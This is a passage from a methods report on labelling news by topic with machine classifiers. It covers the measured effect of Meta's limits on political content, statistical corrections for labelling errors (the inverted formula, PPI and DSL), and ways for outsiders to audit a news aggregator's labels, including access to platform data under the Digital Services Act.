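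The most quoted figure for the damage on Instagram is poorly supported. *Meta's Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024), by Accountable Tech, a campaign group that opposed the policy, reported that reach had fallen by 65%. The group used 11 weeks of data from five accounts, including Hillary Clinton's. It fitted a trend line to each account's average reach per post, found an average decline of 6.5% a week, and multiplied by ten. It did not compare these accounts with ones that avoided politics. Its data also began only about a week before it believed the limits took effect, which is too short a time to establish the accounts' normal reach.

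The evidence for Facebook is much better. For *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) collected 5.2 million posts by 40 American news organisations and used reactions such as likes as a proxy for how many people saw each post. The table gives their estimates for a typical post.

| Period | Reactions per news post |
|---|---|
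| March 2018 to April 2020 | 1,551 |
| April 2020 to March 2021 | 2,397 |
| June 2023 to April 2024 | 520 |
| April to December 2024 | 633 |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | 1,193 |

Talaga and colleagues report a fall of 78%, which matches the drop from the second row to the third. The second row is an unusually high starting point because it includes the 2020 election and the first year of the pandemic. Measured from the calmer period before it, the fall is still 66%.

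The outlets kept posting about as often, and visits to some of their websites stayed fairly steady. Reactions to 21 pages outside news, such as Netflix's and the NFL's, rose over the same period. A general decline of Facebook or of interest in news is therefore unlikely to explain the whole drop. But these comparisons don't separate the effect of the political label from the effects of other changes Facebook made to its ranking of news in those years.

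They also cannot show how many labels were wrong. The 78% covers everything the outlets posted, including any sport and weather. If Facebook had demoted only political posts, those posts would have needed to attract at least 78% of all reactions beforehand, which is possible after an election year. But the demotion may well have affected other posts too. Stepanov and Gupta warned in August 2021 that the changes would affect public affairs content more broadly and might reduce publishers' traffic.

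Meta ended the limits in January 2025. It now says in *Our Approach to Political Content* that it treats political posts more like other content and may recommend them, with controls for people who want fewer. Reactions to news nearly doubled around that time but remained at half their 2020–21 level. Talaga and colleagues acknowledge that Donald Trump's return to office that month may explain part of the increase.

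Their results also partly support the limits. Around elections, low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions per post, but they lost this advantage while the limits were in force. When the limits ended, reactions recovered for low- and medium-quality outlets but not for the best ones. Facebook's own surveys found that people in the tests saw less content they did not find valuable. The company had an interest in that result, but the complaint behind the policy was probably real.

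Redress came too late to matter for this policy. In April 2024 the European Commission opened an investigation into Meta that covered, among other things, whether its demotion of political content met EU rules on transparency and users' right to challenge decisions (Eunews, 2024). In November 2026, almost two years after Meta had abandoned the political limits, the Commission made Meta's promises to simplify complaints binding and gave it four months to comply. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), the EU's rules on complaints cover posts that a platform has demoted as well as those it has removed.

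### What readers see and what they know

Reactions are only a proxy for what people see, but outside researchers rarely have better data. Zaman, Couto and Garimella (2026), in *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook*, obtained lists of the pages and groups that 1,115 American users followed, and used a language model to label the posts. They found that 18% of the posts were political, whereas Facebook says that politics makes up about 3% of what Americans see.

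Content from sources that people follow made up only 30% to 40% of what they saw on Facebook in 2021 and 2022. If 18% of that content was political, it would account for 5% to 7% of everything they saw, about twice Facebook's figure. The sixfold gap therefore does not mean that Facebook hid five political posts out of six. Ranking or a difference between the two definitions of politics could explain the remaining gap, but outsiders cannot tell which without Facebook's labels for the same posts.

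Zaman and colleagues had GPT-5 sort pages by title, then had a separate classifier label each post. They found that political posts often appeared on non-political pages. This is relevant to rules like the Australian one because a service that labels whole pages or domains will miss such posts and restrict harmless ones elsewhere.

Comparing the reach of opposing political sides would not reveal the effect of a topic label either. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) followed 2,753 videos from 67 political accounts on three disputed topics and found no significant difference in reach between the sides. This is good evidence against a large bias by viewpoint on those topics. However, a label that demotes all political videos would reduce both sides' reach without creating a gap between them.

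There is even less evidence about effects on readers' knowledge. Talaga and colleagues cite research showing that exposure to news increases knowledge and reduces misperceptions, so it is reasonable to expect a large fall in visibility to leave some people less informed. They did not test this, and leave the effects on users and public opinion to later work.

An aggregator could run an experiment to measure how a missing label affects what people read. When an editor corrects a missed environment label, it could send the story at once to a random half of the topic's followers and an hour later to the rest. The difference in how much the two halves read the story during that hour would be the effect of the missing label. The aggregator would have to exempt urgent warnings.

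Measuring knowledge would be far harder. Suppose the label brings the story to an extra 2% of followers, half of them remember its main fact, and 30% of followers would have known that fact anyway. The label then raises knowledge by less than one percentage point. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a one-point rise, the aggregator would need survey answers from about 33,000 people in each half.

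## Correcting counts and trends based on machine labels

Topic labels that are accurate enough for readers can still give a media researcher the wrong total. A reader can skip a few misplaced stories on a topic page, but a count includes them and omits the stories the model missed, and these two errors do not always cancel out.

Researchers rarely correct their results for labelling errors. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023) reviewed 48 studies from 2013 to 2021 that used trained text classifiers. Of these, 90% reported simple statistics such as shares and 85% reported measures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors.

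### From the true share to the observed share

For a single topic, the share of stories that receive the label is

observed share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

The false positive rate is the share of stories on other subjects that wrongly receive the label. Suppose 10% of an outlet's stories are about the environment, and the model has a recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.03. Correct environment labels then make up 8.5% of all stories (0.10 × 0.85) and wrong ones 2.7% (0.90 × 0.03), so the observed share is 11.2%. The count is 12% too high, even though the model correctly classifies 95.8% of stories as environmental or not.

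Anyone who knows the two error rates can turn the formula round:

true share = (observed share − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In this example, that is (0.112 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.082 / 0.82 = 10%, the true figure. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Labelling more stories does not remove the error. With 400,000 stories, the usual margin of error would be 0.1 percentage points, and the researcher would report a share between 11.1% and 11.3%, a range that excludes the true figure.

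The size and direction of the error depend on how common the topic is. The table uses the same recall and false positive rate throughout.

| True share | Observed share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 4.6% |
| 10% | 11.2% |
| 12% | 12.8% |
| 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 30% | 27.6% |

A rare topic can appear more than twice as common as it is, because the model might mislabel some of the many other stories as belonging to it. Common topics appear rarer than they are.

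Changes in a topic's share also look smaller in the machine labels. If the true share rises from 10% to 12%, the observed share rises from 11.2% to 12.84%, or 1.64 points instead of 2. In this model, the observed change is the true change times the difference between recall and the false positive rate, which is 0.82 here. For Économie in the FrenchNews-7 test on new publishers, that difference was only about 0.5, so the labels would show about half of any change in economic coverage. The direction of the change would still be correct, provided both error rates stayed the same.

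### When error rates differ between outlets

Suppose a second outlet also devotes 10% of its stories to the environment but writes about it in ways the model recognises less well, so recall is 0.70. Its observed share would be 9.7%, and a researcher comparing the two outlets would report a gap of 1.5 points that does not exist. A fall in recall from one year to the next would also produce a false decline. As *Benchmark Illusion* explains, the comparison will be biased unless error rates are equal across the groups and periods being compared.

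Applying the first outlet's error rates to both outlets widens the false gap to 1.8 points, because the second outlet's corrected share becomes (0.097 − 0.03) / 0.82, or 8.2%. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) studied this mistake in cases where language models grade other models' answers. The correction divides any mismatch in error rates by recall minus the false positive rate, so the same mismatch causes a larger error when the labels are poor. In a test on biology questions, the graders judged one model's answers much better than the other's, and using one set of error rates for both produced a confident difference in the wrong direction. The same arithmetic applies to news outlets, although the test did not cover them.

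The inverted formula can also give a negative share, which is impossible. This happens whenever the observed share is below the false positive rate, as *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out for medical testing. If the model labelled 2.5% of a sports site's stories as environment, the formula would give −0.6%. Most likely, the model produces false positives less often on that site than on the stories used to measure the rate.

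### How often wrong labels change a conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of this problem. Its title refers to "p-hacking", the practice of adjusting an analysis until the result is statistically significant. The study used 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets that already had reference labels. Topic was one of many kinds of task, which also included stance, ideology, hate speech and humour. Eighteen LLMs, from models with one billion parameters up to GPT-4o, labelled the texts using at least five prompts per task.

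Baumann and colleagues then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos in the UK contained more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran every test with the reference labels and again with each model's labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels produced a significant difference where the reference labels did not, produced none where the reference labels did, or produced one in the opposite direction.

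| Model | False difference | Missed difference | Reversed difference | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, so it gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real difference. By this measure, the smallest models' labels were barely better than random ones.

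The risk of a wrong conclusion varied by task, so the 31% is not the chance that a comparison of news topics will be wrong. For some models, the risk was as low as 5% for humour and above 65% for ideology, factuality and framing. The standard was also strict, because results just above and just below the significance threshold counted as opposite conclusions, and errors were most common near that threshold. But even when GPT-4o's labels revealed a real difference in the right direction, its estimated size was wrong by 40% on average.

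High accuracy offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 0.93 and still led to them half the time. TeBlunthuis and colleagues show how this can happen with a widely used classifier of toxic comments. It was 92% accurate on 448,000 comments from news sites, but it was more likely to mislabel comments as toxic if they mentioned the writer's race or ethnicity. An analysis using its labels found a link between toxicity and the number of likes that an analysis using human labels did not.

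Agreement between human annotators did not predict the risk either, so a high alpha does not guarantee that a model's labels will support the right conclusion. Ambiguity may still matter, though. Baumann and colleagues had removed texts on which annotators disagreed, and most of the tasks with a known alpha had a value of exactly 1. With so little variation, they could easily have missed a real relationship.

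More recent evidence suggests that ambiguity does matter. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, had 13 LLMs and three human coders label 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both released in 2026. All but the oldest model agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. The models disagreed with one another about three times as much on texts that divided the coders. Current models may therefore carry less risk than GPT-4o did, though ambiguous texts remain a problem.

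Baumann and colleagues also showed how easily someone could choose a model and prompt to suit a conclusion. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. Even among the seven best models, this was possible for 70%. Researchers who publish topic counts should therefore choose the model and prompt before seeing the results, then report how the counts change under other reasonable choices.

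### Adding noise to a long-term trend

In the FrenchNews-7 study, Sobhy tested whether labelling errors could overturn a trend. The classifier labelled 1.94 million articles that 13 French outlets published between 2022 and 2025. For each month, Sobhy measured how much the outlets' topic mixes differed, using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical. The average across pairs of outlets rose from 0.098 in the first two years to 0.128 in the last two, suggesting that the outlets' coverage was diverging.

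Sobhy then added simulated errors to the labels 10,000 times and recalculated the trend.

| Simulated error rate | Increase in divergence |
|---|---|
| None added | 0.0296 |
| 20% | 0.0181 |
| 25% | 0.0156 |

The added errors removed 39% to 47% of the increase but did not reverse it. This is reassuring about random errors, but the simulation used a single error rate for the whole collection. Errors at a constant rate make all the outlets look more alike in both periods, so they should shrink the trend and are unlikely to reverse it. The real errors, however, were concentrated in a few categories. If the classifier became worse at recognising one outlet's economic coverage in 2024, its errors could create a false difference between outlets.

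The simulation also added errors to labels that already contained some, since about 18% were wrong on the articles Sobhy could check. It therefore tests how sensitive the trend is to further noise, but does not estimate the trend with correct labels. A stronger test would draw errors from confusion tables measured separately for each outlet and year. Sobhy advises researchers not to rely on the classifier for long-term counts of Économie or Société without additional checks.

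### Correcting with a random human sample

A researcher can have people label a random sample of the stories being counted instead of relying on error rates measured elsewhere. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses that sample to estimate how far the model over-counts or under-counts, then corrects the model's total by that amount.

Suppose the model labels 11.2% of an archive as environment, and the true share is 10%. In a random sample of 683 stories, people find 80 about the environment, or 11.7%, because the sample contains too many of them by chance. The model labels 86 of the 683 as environment, which is six too many, or 0.9 points. The corrected share is therefore 11.2% − 0.9%, or 10.3%. This is closer to the truth than either the model's count or the human sample alone, because the model labels a larger share of the sample than of the archive as environment, a sign that the sample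 is unusual.

A refined version, PPI++, decides how much weight to give the model:

corrected share = human share in sample + weight × (model's share in archive − model's share in sample)

A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the model. The method chooses the weight that makes the estimate most precise, so poor labels count for less. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derived formulas for the precision of these methods and proved that, in large samples, PPI is more precise than the inverted formula. Their formulas give the approximate margins of error below for 683 human labels and a very large archive, with recall of 0.85 and a false positive rate of 0.03.

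| Method | Topic with a 10% share | Topic with a 2% share |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.2 points | ±1.0 points |
| Inverted formula | ±1.8 | ±1.6 |
| PPI | ±1.5 | ±1.3 |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 | ±0.9 |

For the more common topic, adding the model's labels through PPI++ improves the estimate as much as raising the number of human labels from 683 to about 1,740. For the rare topic, ordinary PPI and the inverted formula both give worse estimates than the human labels alone. PPI++ avoids this by reducing the model's weight to 0.36, but the gain is small.

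Detecting a trend takes more human labels than estimating a single share. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 10% to 12%, a researcher would need about 1,450 human labels in each period with PPI++, or 3,840 without the model's labels. The sample must come from both periods, and comparing outlets likewise requires labels from each outlet.

Design-based supervised learning (DSL) extends the idea to more complex analyses, such as a regression comparing outlets while allowing for the month. It also permits unequal sampling, which helps with rare topics. Chew and Williams (2026), in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, set out the standard method:

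1. Predict the human label of every story from the machine label and other known facts, such as the outlet.
2. For each story that people labelled, take the human label minus the prediction, divide by the story's chance of being sampled, and add the result to the prediction.
3. Use these adjusted values in place of labels in the analysis.

For example, a story might have a prediction of 0.76, with one in five such stories sent to a person for labelling. If the person says the story is about the environment, its adjusted value is 0.76 + 0.24 / 0.2, or 1.96. If not, the value is 0.76 − 0.76 / 0.2, or −3.04. Neither value makes sense as a label for one story, but the average over many stories is correct. Poor predictions make that average less precise but do not bias it.

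The guarantee holds only if every story has a known, nonzero chance of being selected for human labelling, so reader complaints cannot serve as the sample. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), which introduced DSL and found low bias on 18 tasks, also assumes that the whole collection exists from the start. An aggregator that publishes monthly counts would have to keep adding human labels as the news changes.

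### When human labels alone do better

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) explains that, in theory, a PPI correction with a well-chosen weight is at least as precise as human data alone, provided both samples are large enough. Experiments on real data have given more mixed results.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) compared two correction methods, PPI and DSL, with expert labels alone on four datasets. The researchers measured how close each approach came to the result of having experts label everything. On average, both corrections beat expert labels alone, and DSL did better than PPI. But on a misinformation dataset, DSL was worse than both PPI and expert labels alone at every sample size, and the researchers could not identify why. They used at least 200 expert labels throughout because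 the corrections were unstable with fewer.

Baumann and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. With 100 human labels and no model, researchers would have found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% or more when they mixed human and machine labels without correction. DSL and a related method reduced these false findings, but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences than the uncorrected mixture. With 1,000 human labels, using only those labels gave the lowest overall risk on average, about 20%.

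The two studies measured different things. An estimate can move closer to the truth and still fall on the wrong side of a significance threshold. Baumann and colleagues also used datasets of at most 10,000 texts each, and humans labelled up to 70% of a dataset, so the model's labels could add little. An aggregator's archive is far larger, so correction should be more useful there.

When a single outlet has fewer than about 200 human labels, or the model recognises a topic poorly, it is safer to report the share estimated from human labels alone, with its margin of error. With a larger sample and a good model, correction is usually worth trying. Publishing the human-only estimate beside the corrected one lets readers see whether the model changed the result.

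### When the human labels are uncertain

All these methods treat the human labels as correct. If two labellers both tend to file court rulings under economy, a correction will reproduce that mistake. Chew and Williams propose a version of DSL for samples in which an adjudicator has reviewed only some stories. It uses the adjudicated stories to correct the other human labels, then uses the corrected human labels to correct the model's. In simulations and tests on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the adjudicated labels alone, when the other labels contained useful information. The adjudicator can concentrate on stories the labellers disagreed about, but must also review a random sample of those they agreed on.

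Some stories have no single correct label even after adjudication, so Nakamura and colleagues suggest reporting a topic's share as a range. If 85 of 1,000 stories are clearly about the environment and another 40 could reasonably go either way, the share is between 8.5% (none of the 40 count) and 12.5% (all of them do). They use disagreement between several LLMs to estimate which stories are ambiguous, then correct that estimate with human checks on a random subset, so that people don't have to read the whole archive.

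A range this wide would hide a rise from 10% to 12%, although treating ambiguous stories the same way in both years might still reveal it. Clearer definitions can narrow the range. When Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one of their tasks, agreement among the three coders (alpha) rose from 0.27 to 0.64.

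## Auditing an aggregator from outside

An aggregator can check its labels against every story it has stored. Publishers, researchers and regulators usually see only what the app or website shows, so they have to collect the labels before they can test them. They can do this in several ways without access to the model or its logs.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recording topic pages at set times | Stories that don't belong on a page | Stories left off the page |
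| Sampling publishers' full output | Stories missing from a page | Whether a missing story had the wrong label or just a low rank |
| Relabelling stories blind | How often labels are wrong, by topic | Errors in stories that nobody collected |
| Comparing the same story across services | Stories that at least one service has probably mislabelled | Mistakes that the services share |
| Using test accounts with different settings | Effects of location and followed topics | What people with years of reading history see |

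### Recording what a service shows

In *Auditing News Curation Systems*, Bandy and Diakopoulos (2019) provided an early model for collecting such data. They studied two sections of Apple News in the United States: Top Stories, which editors chose, and Trending Stories, which an algorithm chose. The app offered no way to download its data, so they wrote a program that operated a simulated iPhone, opened the app and copied the link to each story.

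The researchers first tested how Trending Stories worked to determine how much data they would have to collect. The list changed every 20 minutes on average, and sometimes after only six. A simulated phone at Apple's headquarters showed the same stories as another moved through the 50 state capitals. To check for personalisation, the researchers paid people $4 each to take a screenshot exactly on the hour. In the 83 screenshots taken at the right time, nearly all the headlines matched those on a simulated phone with no reading history, and the few that differed had appeared on that phone just before its last update.

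One simulated phone could therefore represent almost all American users of these sections. Bandy and Diakopoulos ran it for 62 days and collected 1,268 Top Stories and 3,144 Trending Stories. The three most common sources supplied 45% of Trending Stories but only 24% of Top Stories. Trending Stories also had more celebrity coverage.

These findings concern which stories Apple News selected. Bandy and Diakopoulos compared subjects by counting phrases in headlines and did not check whether any topic label was correct. Their collection methods would still work for a study of labels, but the collection program would need to restart the app. They discovered by accident that the list of stories never changed when they left the app open for 12 hours, so a program that did not restart it would have recorded the same page repeatedly.

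An audit that collects pages too rarely can undercount short-lived stories. These may include the breaking news that a service labels most hurriedly. If a program visits a page once an hour, it has a one in three chance of recording a story that stays there for 20 minutes.

Audits of aggregators' topic labels seem to be rare, and more recent work has also tended to study selection and ranking. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025) followed Reddit's r/popular feed for 11 months. It needed no test accounts because anyone can view the feed. *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) used automated browsers with no cookies to open YouTube's French news section during the 2022 presidential campaign and follow four autoplayed videos. People then labelled the recommended videos by source type and political orientation, but the study did not use these labels to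 check YouTube's own topic labels.

### Finding the missing stories

Relabelling the stories on a topic page measures only precision. To measure recall, an auditor has to sample from everything the publishers produced.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) shows how to collect such a sample, although its subject was AI-written articles. The researchers checked the RSS feeds of 1,528 newspapers about twice a week for three months and downloaded up to 50 recent articles from each. A small language model then assigned IPTC topics to the articles. An auditor would need to check more often, because 50 articles cover only half a day at a newspaper that publishes 100 a day.

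Suppose an auditor samples 2,000 stories from publishers' feeds, and people judge 80 of them to be about the environment. The auditor then looks for those 80 on the aggregator.

| Where the story appeared | Stories |
|---|---|
| On the environment page | 44 |
| Only under another topic | 20 |
| Nowhere on the service | 16 |

The environment page has 44 of the 80 stories, or 55%. The aggregator carried only 64 of the 80, and it may have left out the other 16 for reasons unrelated to their topic, such as already having another version of the same report. Among the 64 stories it carried, recall is 69%. Even that figure could be too low if the page shows only the 30 highest-ranked stories, since some correctly labelled ones would never appear. If the service prints a topic beside each story, the auditor should use that label instead of the story's placement on a page.

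### Relabelling and comparing

People who relabel the stories should not see the aggregator's label, the outlet's name or the web address. Sobhy used this method to check the labels of 300 French articles whose addresses did not identify a section. The person who decided those labels had seen two language models' answers. A second person, who saw only the headline and text, chose the same label for 84% of the articles, so the models' influence probably explains at most a small part of the labels.

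In *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026), two people labelled 400 articles by genre without seeing a model's labels, then discussed their disagreements. The model matched their final label on 372 articles, or 93%. An auditor should expect lower agreement on news topics, because economy and politics are harder to tell apart than celebrity gossip and hard news. The sample also had equal numbers of real and fake articles, so the rate for ordinary news may differ.

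Labellers need the aggregator's own topic definitions. If it publishes none, the auditor has to write some, and a mismatch between the labellers' choice and the aggregator's may then mean only that their definitions differ. An adjudicator can separately mark labels that no reasonable definition would allow, such as "sport" for the steelworks ruling.

Comparing services' labels is an easy way to find stories worth checking. If two services with the same categories label a story differently, at least one of the labels is probably wrong. Matching labels are weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement between two independent people, because both services may use the same model or copy the publisher's section label.

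Test accounts can reveal labels that a service does not display. An auditor could set up one account that follows the environment, one that follows the economy, and an identical copy of each. Differences between identical accounts show how much feeds vary even when the topic followed is the same. If stories like the steelworks ruling keep reaching both economy accounts and neither environment account, the service has probably labelled them as economy stories. A single such story would be weak evidence, since ranking could also explain why it reached only the economy accounts.

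### How Facebook identified political advertisements

A closer model for measuring label accuracy comes from advertising. Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022), in *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, tested how well Facebook identified advertisements about politics, elections and social issues. Advertisers had to declare these advertisements themselves. Facebook reviewed undeclared advertisements, mostly with software, and took down any running ones that it judged to be political.

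Facebook's public Ad Library listed all active advertisements, but non-political ones disappeared from it when they stopped running. Le Pochat and colleagues therefore collected them daily from July 2020 to February 2021, and checked 14 days later whether Facebook had labelled each one political. They recorded 33.8 million advertisements from 215,030 pages. They acknowledged that Facebook's terms might prohibit automated collection, but argued that the public interest justified it.

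Three of the researchers looked for false labels in a random sample of 300 American advertisements that Facebook had detected as political. They applied Facebook's own definition. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.81 across these advertisements and another 300 that advertisers had declared as political.

| Researchers' judgement | Detected advertisements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not political | 166 | 55% |
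| Political | 65 | 22% |
| No agreement | 69 | 23% |

Le Pochat and colleagues report a precision of 0.45, which counts the 69 disputed advertisements as correctly labelled. Excluding those advertisements gives 0.28, and counting them all as errors gives 0.22. Facebook's labels were poor by any of these measures, but an audit should report the whole range.

Many of the false labels were on ordinary commercial advertisements. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes an ad from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas and another in which SmartNews promoted a local report of 11 new COVID-19 cases. News aggregators ran 39 of the 75 pages with the most detected advertisements, though some of those detections may have been correct.

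Le Pochat and colleagues found missed labels using Facebook's rule that politicians, parties and similar advertisers had to declare every advertisement they ran. Any unlabelled advertisement from them was therefore an error, whatever its content, and the researchers found 116,963 such errors. They estimated recall at 0.22, but this compares detections on all pages with misses on political pages alone. On the political pages, Facebook detected only 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared advertisements, or 4.9%.

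Most political advertising was labelled despite that low figure, because advertisers usually declared it. Fewer than 1% of the advertisements from American political pages lacked the label, compared with 30% to 45% in Argentina, North Macedonia and Malaysia. The audit also excludes advertisements that Facebook stopped before they ran. Facebook said it had rejected about 3.3 million submissions aimed at the United States before the election because the advertisers had not completed its authorisation process. An aggregator's auditor should similarly separate the model's own labels from those copied from publishers, if the service reveals which are which.

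News is harder to audit than the advertisements Le Pochat and colleagues studied. They had a published definition, a public list that included unlabelled items, and a single yes-or-no label. They also had a group of advertisers whose advertisements all needed that label. The nearest equivalent in news is a specialist site, such as a football site, where almost everything should be labelled sport. For a general newspaper, someone has to read each story to check its label.

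### What self-reported data leave out

Auditors can also examine what services report about themselves. The EU's public database of moderation decisions is a good test of how useful such reports are. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, analysed 1.58 billion entries from eight social media platforms, covering March to October 2024, to see whether moderation changed around the European elections in June.

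The researchers found little sign of change, although the platforms had said they were taking special measures for the elections. The platforms may have done less than they said, or taken measures that did not lead to more removals. The categories may also have concealed a change, since platforms put an average of 41% of their decisions in a generic catch-all category called "scope of platform service", compared with 43% when the database was new. TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and LinkedIn left every optional field blank.

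One exception came on 11 September 2024, when LinkedIn reported an unusual number of decisions about comments it had categorised as harmful to civic discourse or elections. The comments dated from mid-July, between the parliamentary election and the choice of the Commission's president. The specific label and the dates allowed Tessa and colleagues to link these decisions to the elections. They could not do the same for a mass suspension of TikTok accounts in May, because TikTok gave only a generic reason.

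Some entries were plainly wrong. In one day, TikTok submitted over 12,000 entries that dated the moderation before the content was published. X reported making 99% of its decisions manually, yet always on the day the content appeared, which is implausible for a platform whose entries mostly concerned synthetic media.

An outsider can spot an impossible date in the database but cannot check a post's category, because the database does not reproduce the post. It also has no entries for posts that a platform should have restricted but did not. An auditor therefore cannot calculate precision or recall from it. An aggregator's published label counts would have the same gaps, though a sudden jump in them could still help an auditor decide where to look.

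### Access under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also gives researchers a legal route to the data of very large platforms and search engines. They can request public data directly from the company under Article 40(12), but they need a national regulator's approval under Article 40(4) for non-public data, which could include internal topic labels. According to the European Commission (2025), applicants must belong to a research institution, study "systemic risks" such as harm to elections, and publish their results free of charge. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access*, from the Irish regulator responsible for most of the platforms, adds that they must first consider whether public data would be enough.

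The route to non-public data opened in October 2025. Regulators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Brandstätter (2026) reported in *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* that no researcher had obtained access by then. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), an account of a conference talk by the researcher Katrin Weller, reports that there were still no approvals in mid-September.

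*If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) describes how its authors' team requested TikTok data related to the 2024 Romanian presidential election on the day the application portal opened. Almost four months later, the Irish regulator rejected the request on five of seven counts. Although the team's members worked full-time at universities, they had not proved they were eligible, because their documents were not in an official language of the deciding authority. Goanta and Iamnitchi advise treating an application as a legal procedure and involving a university's lawyers and its data protection and security staff from the start.

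Most aggregators are probably outside these rules, which apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The list of services in *Regulating pressing systemic risks* includes no dedicated news aggregator. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) reports that the Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. A researcher could therefore request the labels used in YouTube's news section, but probably not SmartNews's labels. The researcher would also have to connect the labels to a systemic risk, which is easier for election stories than for celebrity gossip.

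*Verified Researchers and Data Access*, by the Croatian regulator HAKOM, explains that the rules cover documentation of the data, including change logs, as well as the data itself. An auditor could therefore ask for a random sample of stories with their labels, the model version behind each label and the dates of any changes. Until regulators approve such requests, public data is the more realistic source. The Commission has already enforced the rules on access to public data, including by fining X.

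### Published change logs

Some services publish change logs voluntarily. One is bignews.day, which reads 268 front pages every hour and groups their headlines into stories. Its *Methods log* listed 376 dated changes by early December 2026, with a separate list of corrections. Since 3 October, its data has also identified the model and scoring instructions that produced each score.

A change log helps an auditor avoid mixing results from two versions of a system. The log for bignews.day, for example, shows that on 20 November the site fixed two faults in how it assigned new headlines to stories. An auditor who had collected its stories throughout November should report error rates before and after that date separately. The log also lists the hours when the site failed to read the front pages, which helps the auditor avoid mistaking a gap in the data for a fall in coverage.

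Some of the corrections embarrass the site. For example, it first reported that its shortlist for matching claims succeeded 86.7% of the time in a test, then lowered the figure to about 73% after a fairer count. Such admissions make the log more credible, but it includes only mistakes that the site noticed and chose to publish. The log can help outsiders decide when and where to test, but they would still need to check a sample of labels themselves.

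### A plan for one aggregator

Suppose a university team wants to audit an English-language aggregator that gives each story one of 17 topics and shows it on public topic pages. The team could proceed as follows:

1. In late February 2027, record the topic pages every two minutes for a day, using two identical test accounts and one that follows different topics. Use the results to choose a collection interval and decide whether one account is enough.
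2. From 1 to 28 March, record every topic page at that interval. Collect the RSS feeds of 100 of the aggregator's publishers several times a day.
3. Draw 100 stories at random from each topic page to measure precision, and 3,000 from the feeds to measure recall. Use only one article about each event.
4. Have two people label every story independently from its headline and text, using the aggregator's definitions if it publishes any. A third person settles disagreements without seeing the aggregator's label.
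5. For each topic, report precision, recall among the stories the service carried, and the margins of error. Give each rate twice, counting disputed stories first as correct and then as wrong. Report how often the two labellers agreed.
6. Compare error rates within each topic by outlet, by region and by the groups of people that stories mention.
7. Send the aggregator the list of apparent errors before publication, and publish its reply with the results.
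8. Repeat the audit from 6 September to 3 October 2027, or sooner if the aggregator announces a new model or taxonomy.

The two samples contain 4,700 stories. Labelling each one twice would take about 157 hours at a minute per label. If a topic's precision is about 80%, the estimate will have a margin of error of 8 percentage points. The margin for recall will be wider. If 4% of the feed stories are about the environment and the service carries two thirds of those, the team will have 80 stories for estimating recall, and a recall of 70% will have a margin of 10 points. For a topic that makes up 1% of the feed, the margin would be 20 points, so the team should sample extra stories on rare topics and weight the results.

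Outsiders cannot change the order of categories in the aggregator's prompt or submit edited copies of a story, so they cannot run those tests for bias. A partial substitute is to compare the labels given to the same news agency report in different newspapers, since several often publish it word for word. Suppose the team finds 300 reports that appeared in both a tabloid and a broadsheet. If the aggregator labels 24 of them crime for the tabloid and politics for the broadsheet, and only six the other way round, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The cause could be the outlet's name, or the headline if the newspapers wrote their own.

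The repeat audit is needed because results can go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier audits of TikTok were hard to reproduce and that their findings held only for a short time. In September, the team should mix 200 of the March stories with the new ones without telling the labellers. If the old stories are labelled differently than they were in March, part of any apparent change in the aggregator's accuracy may come from the labellers.
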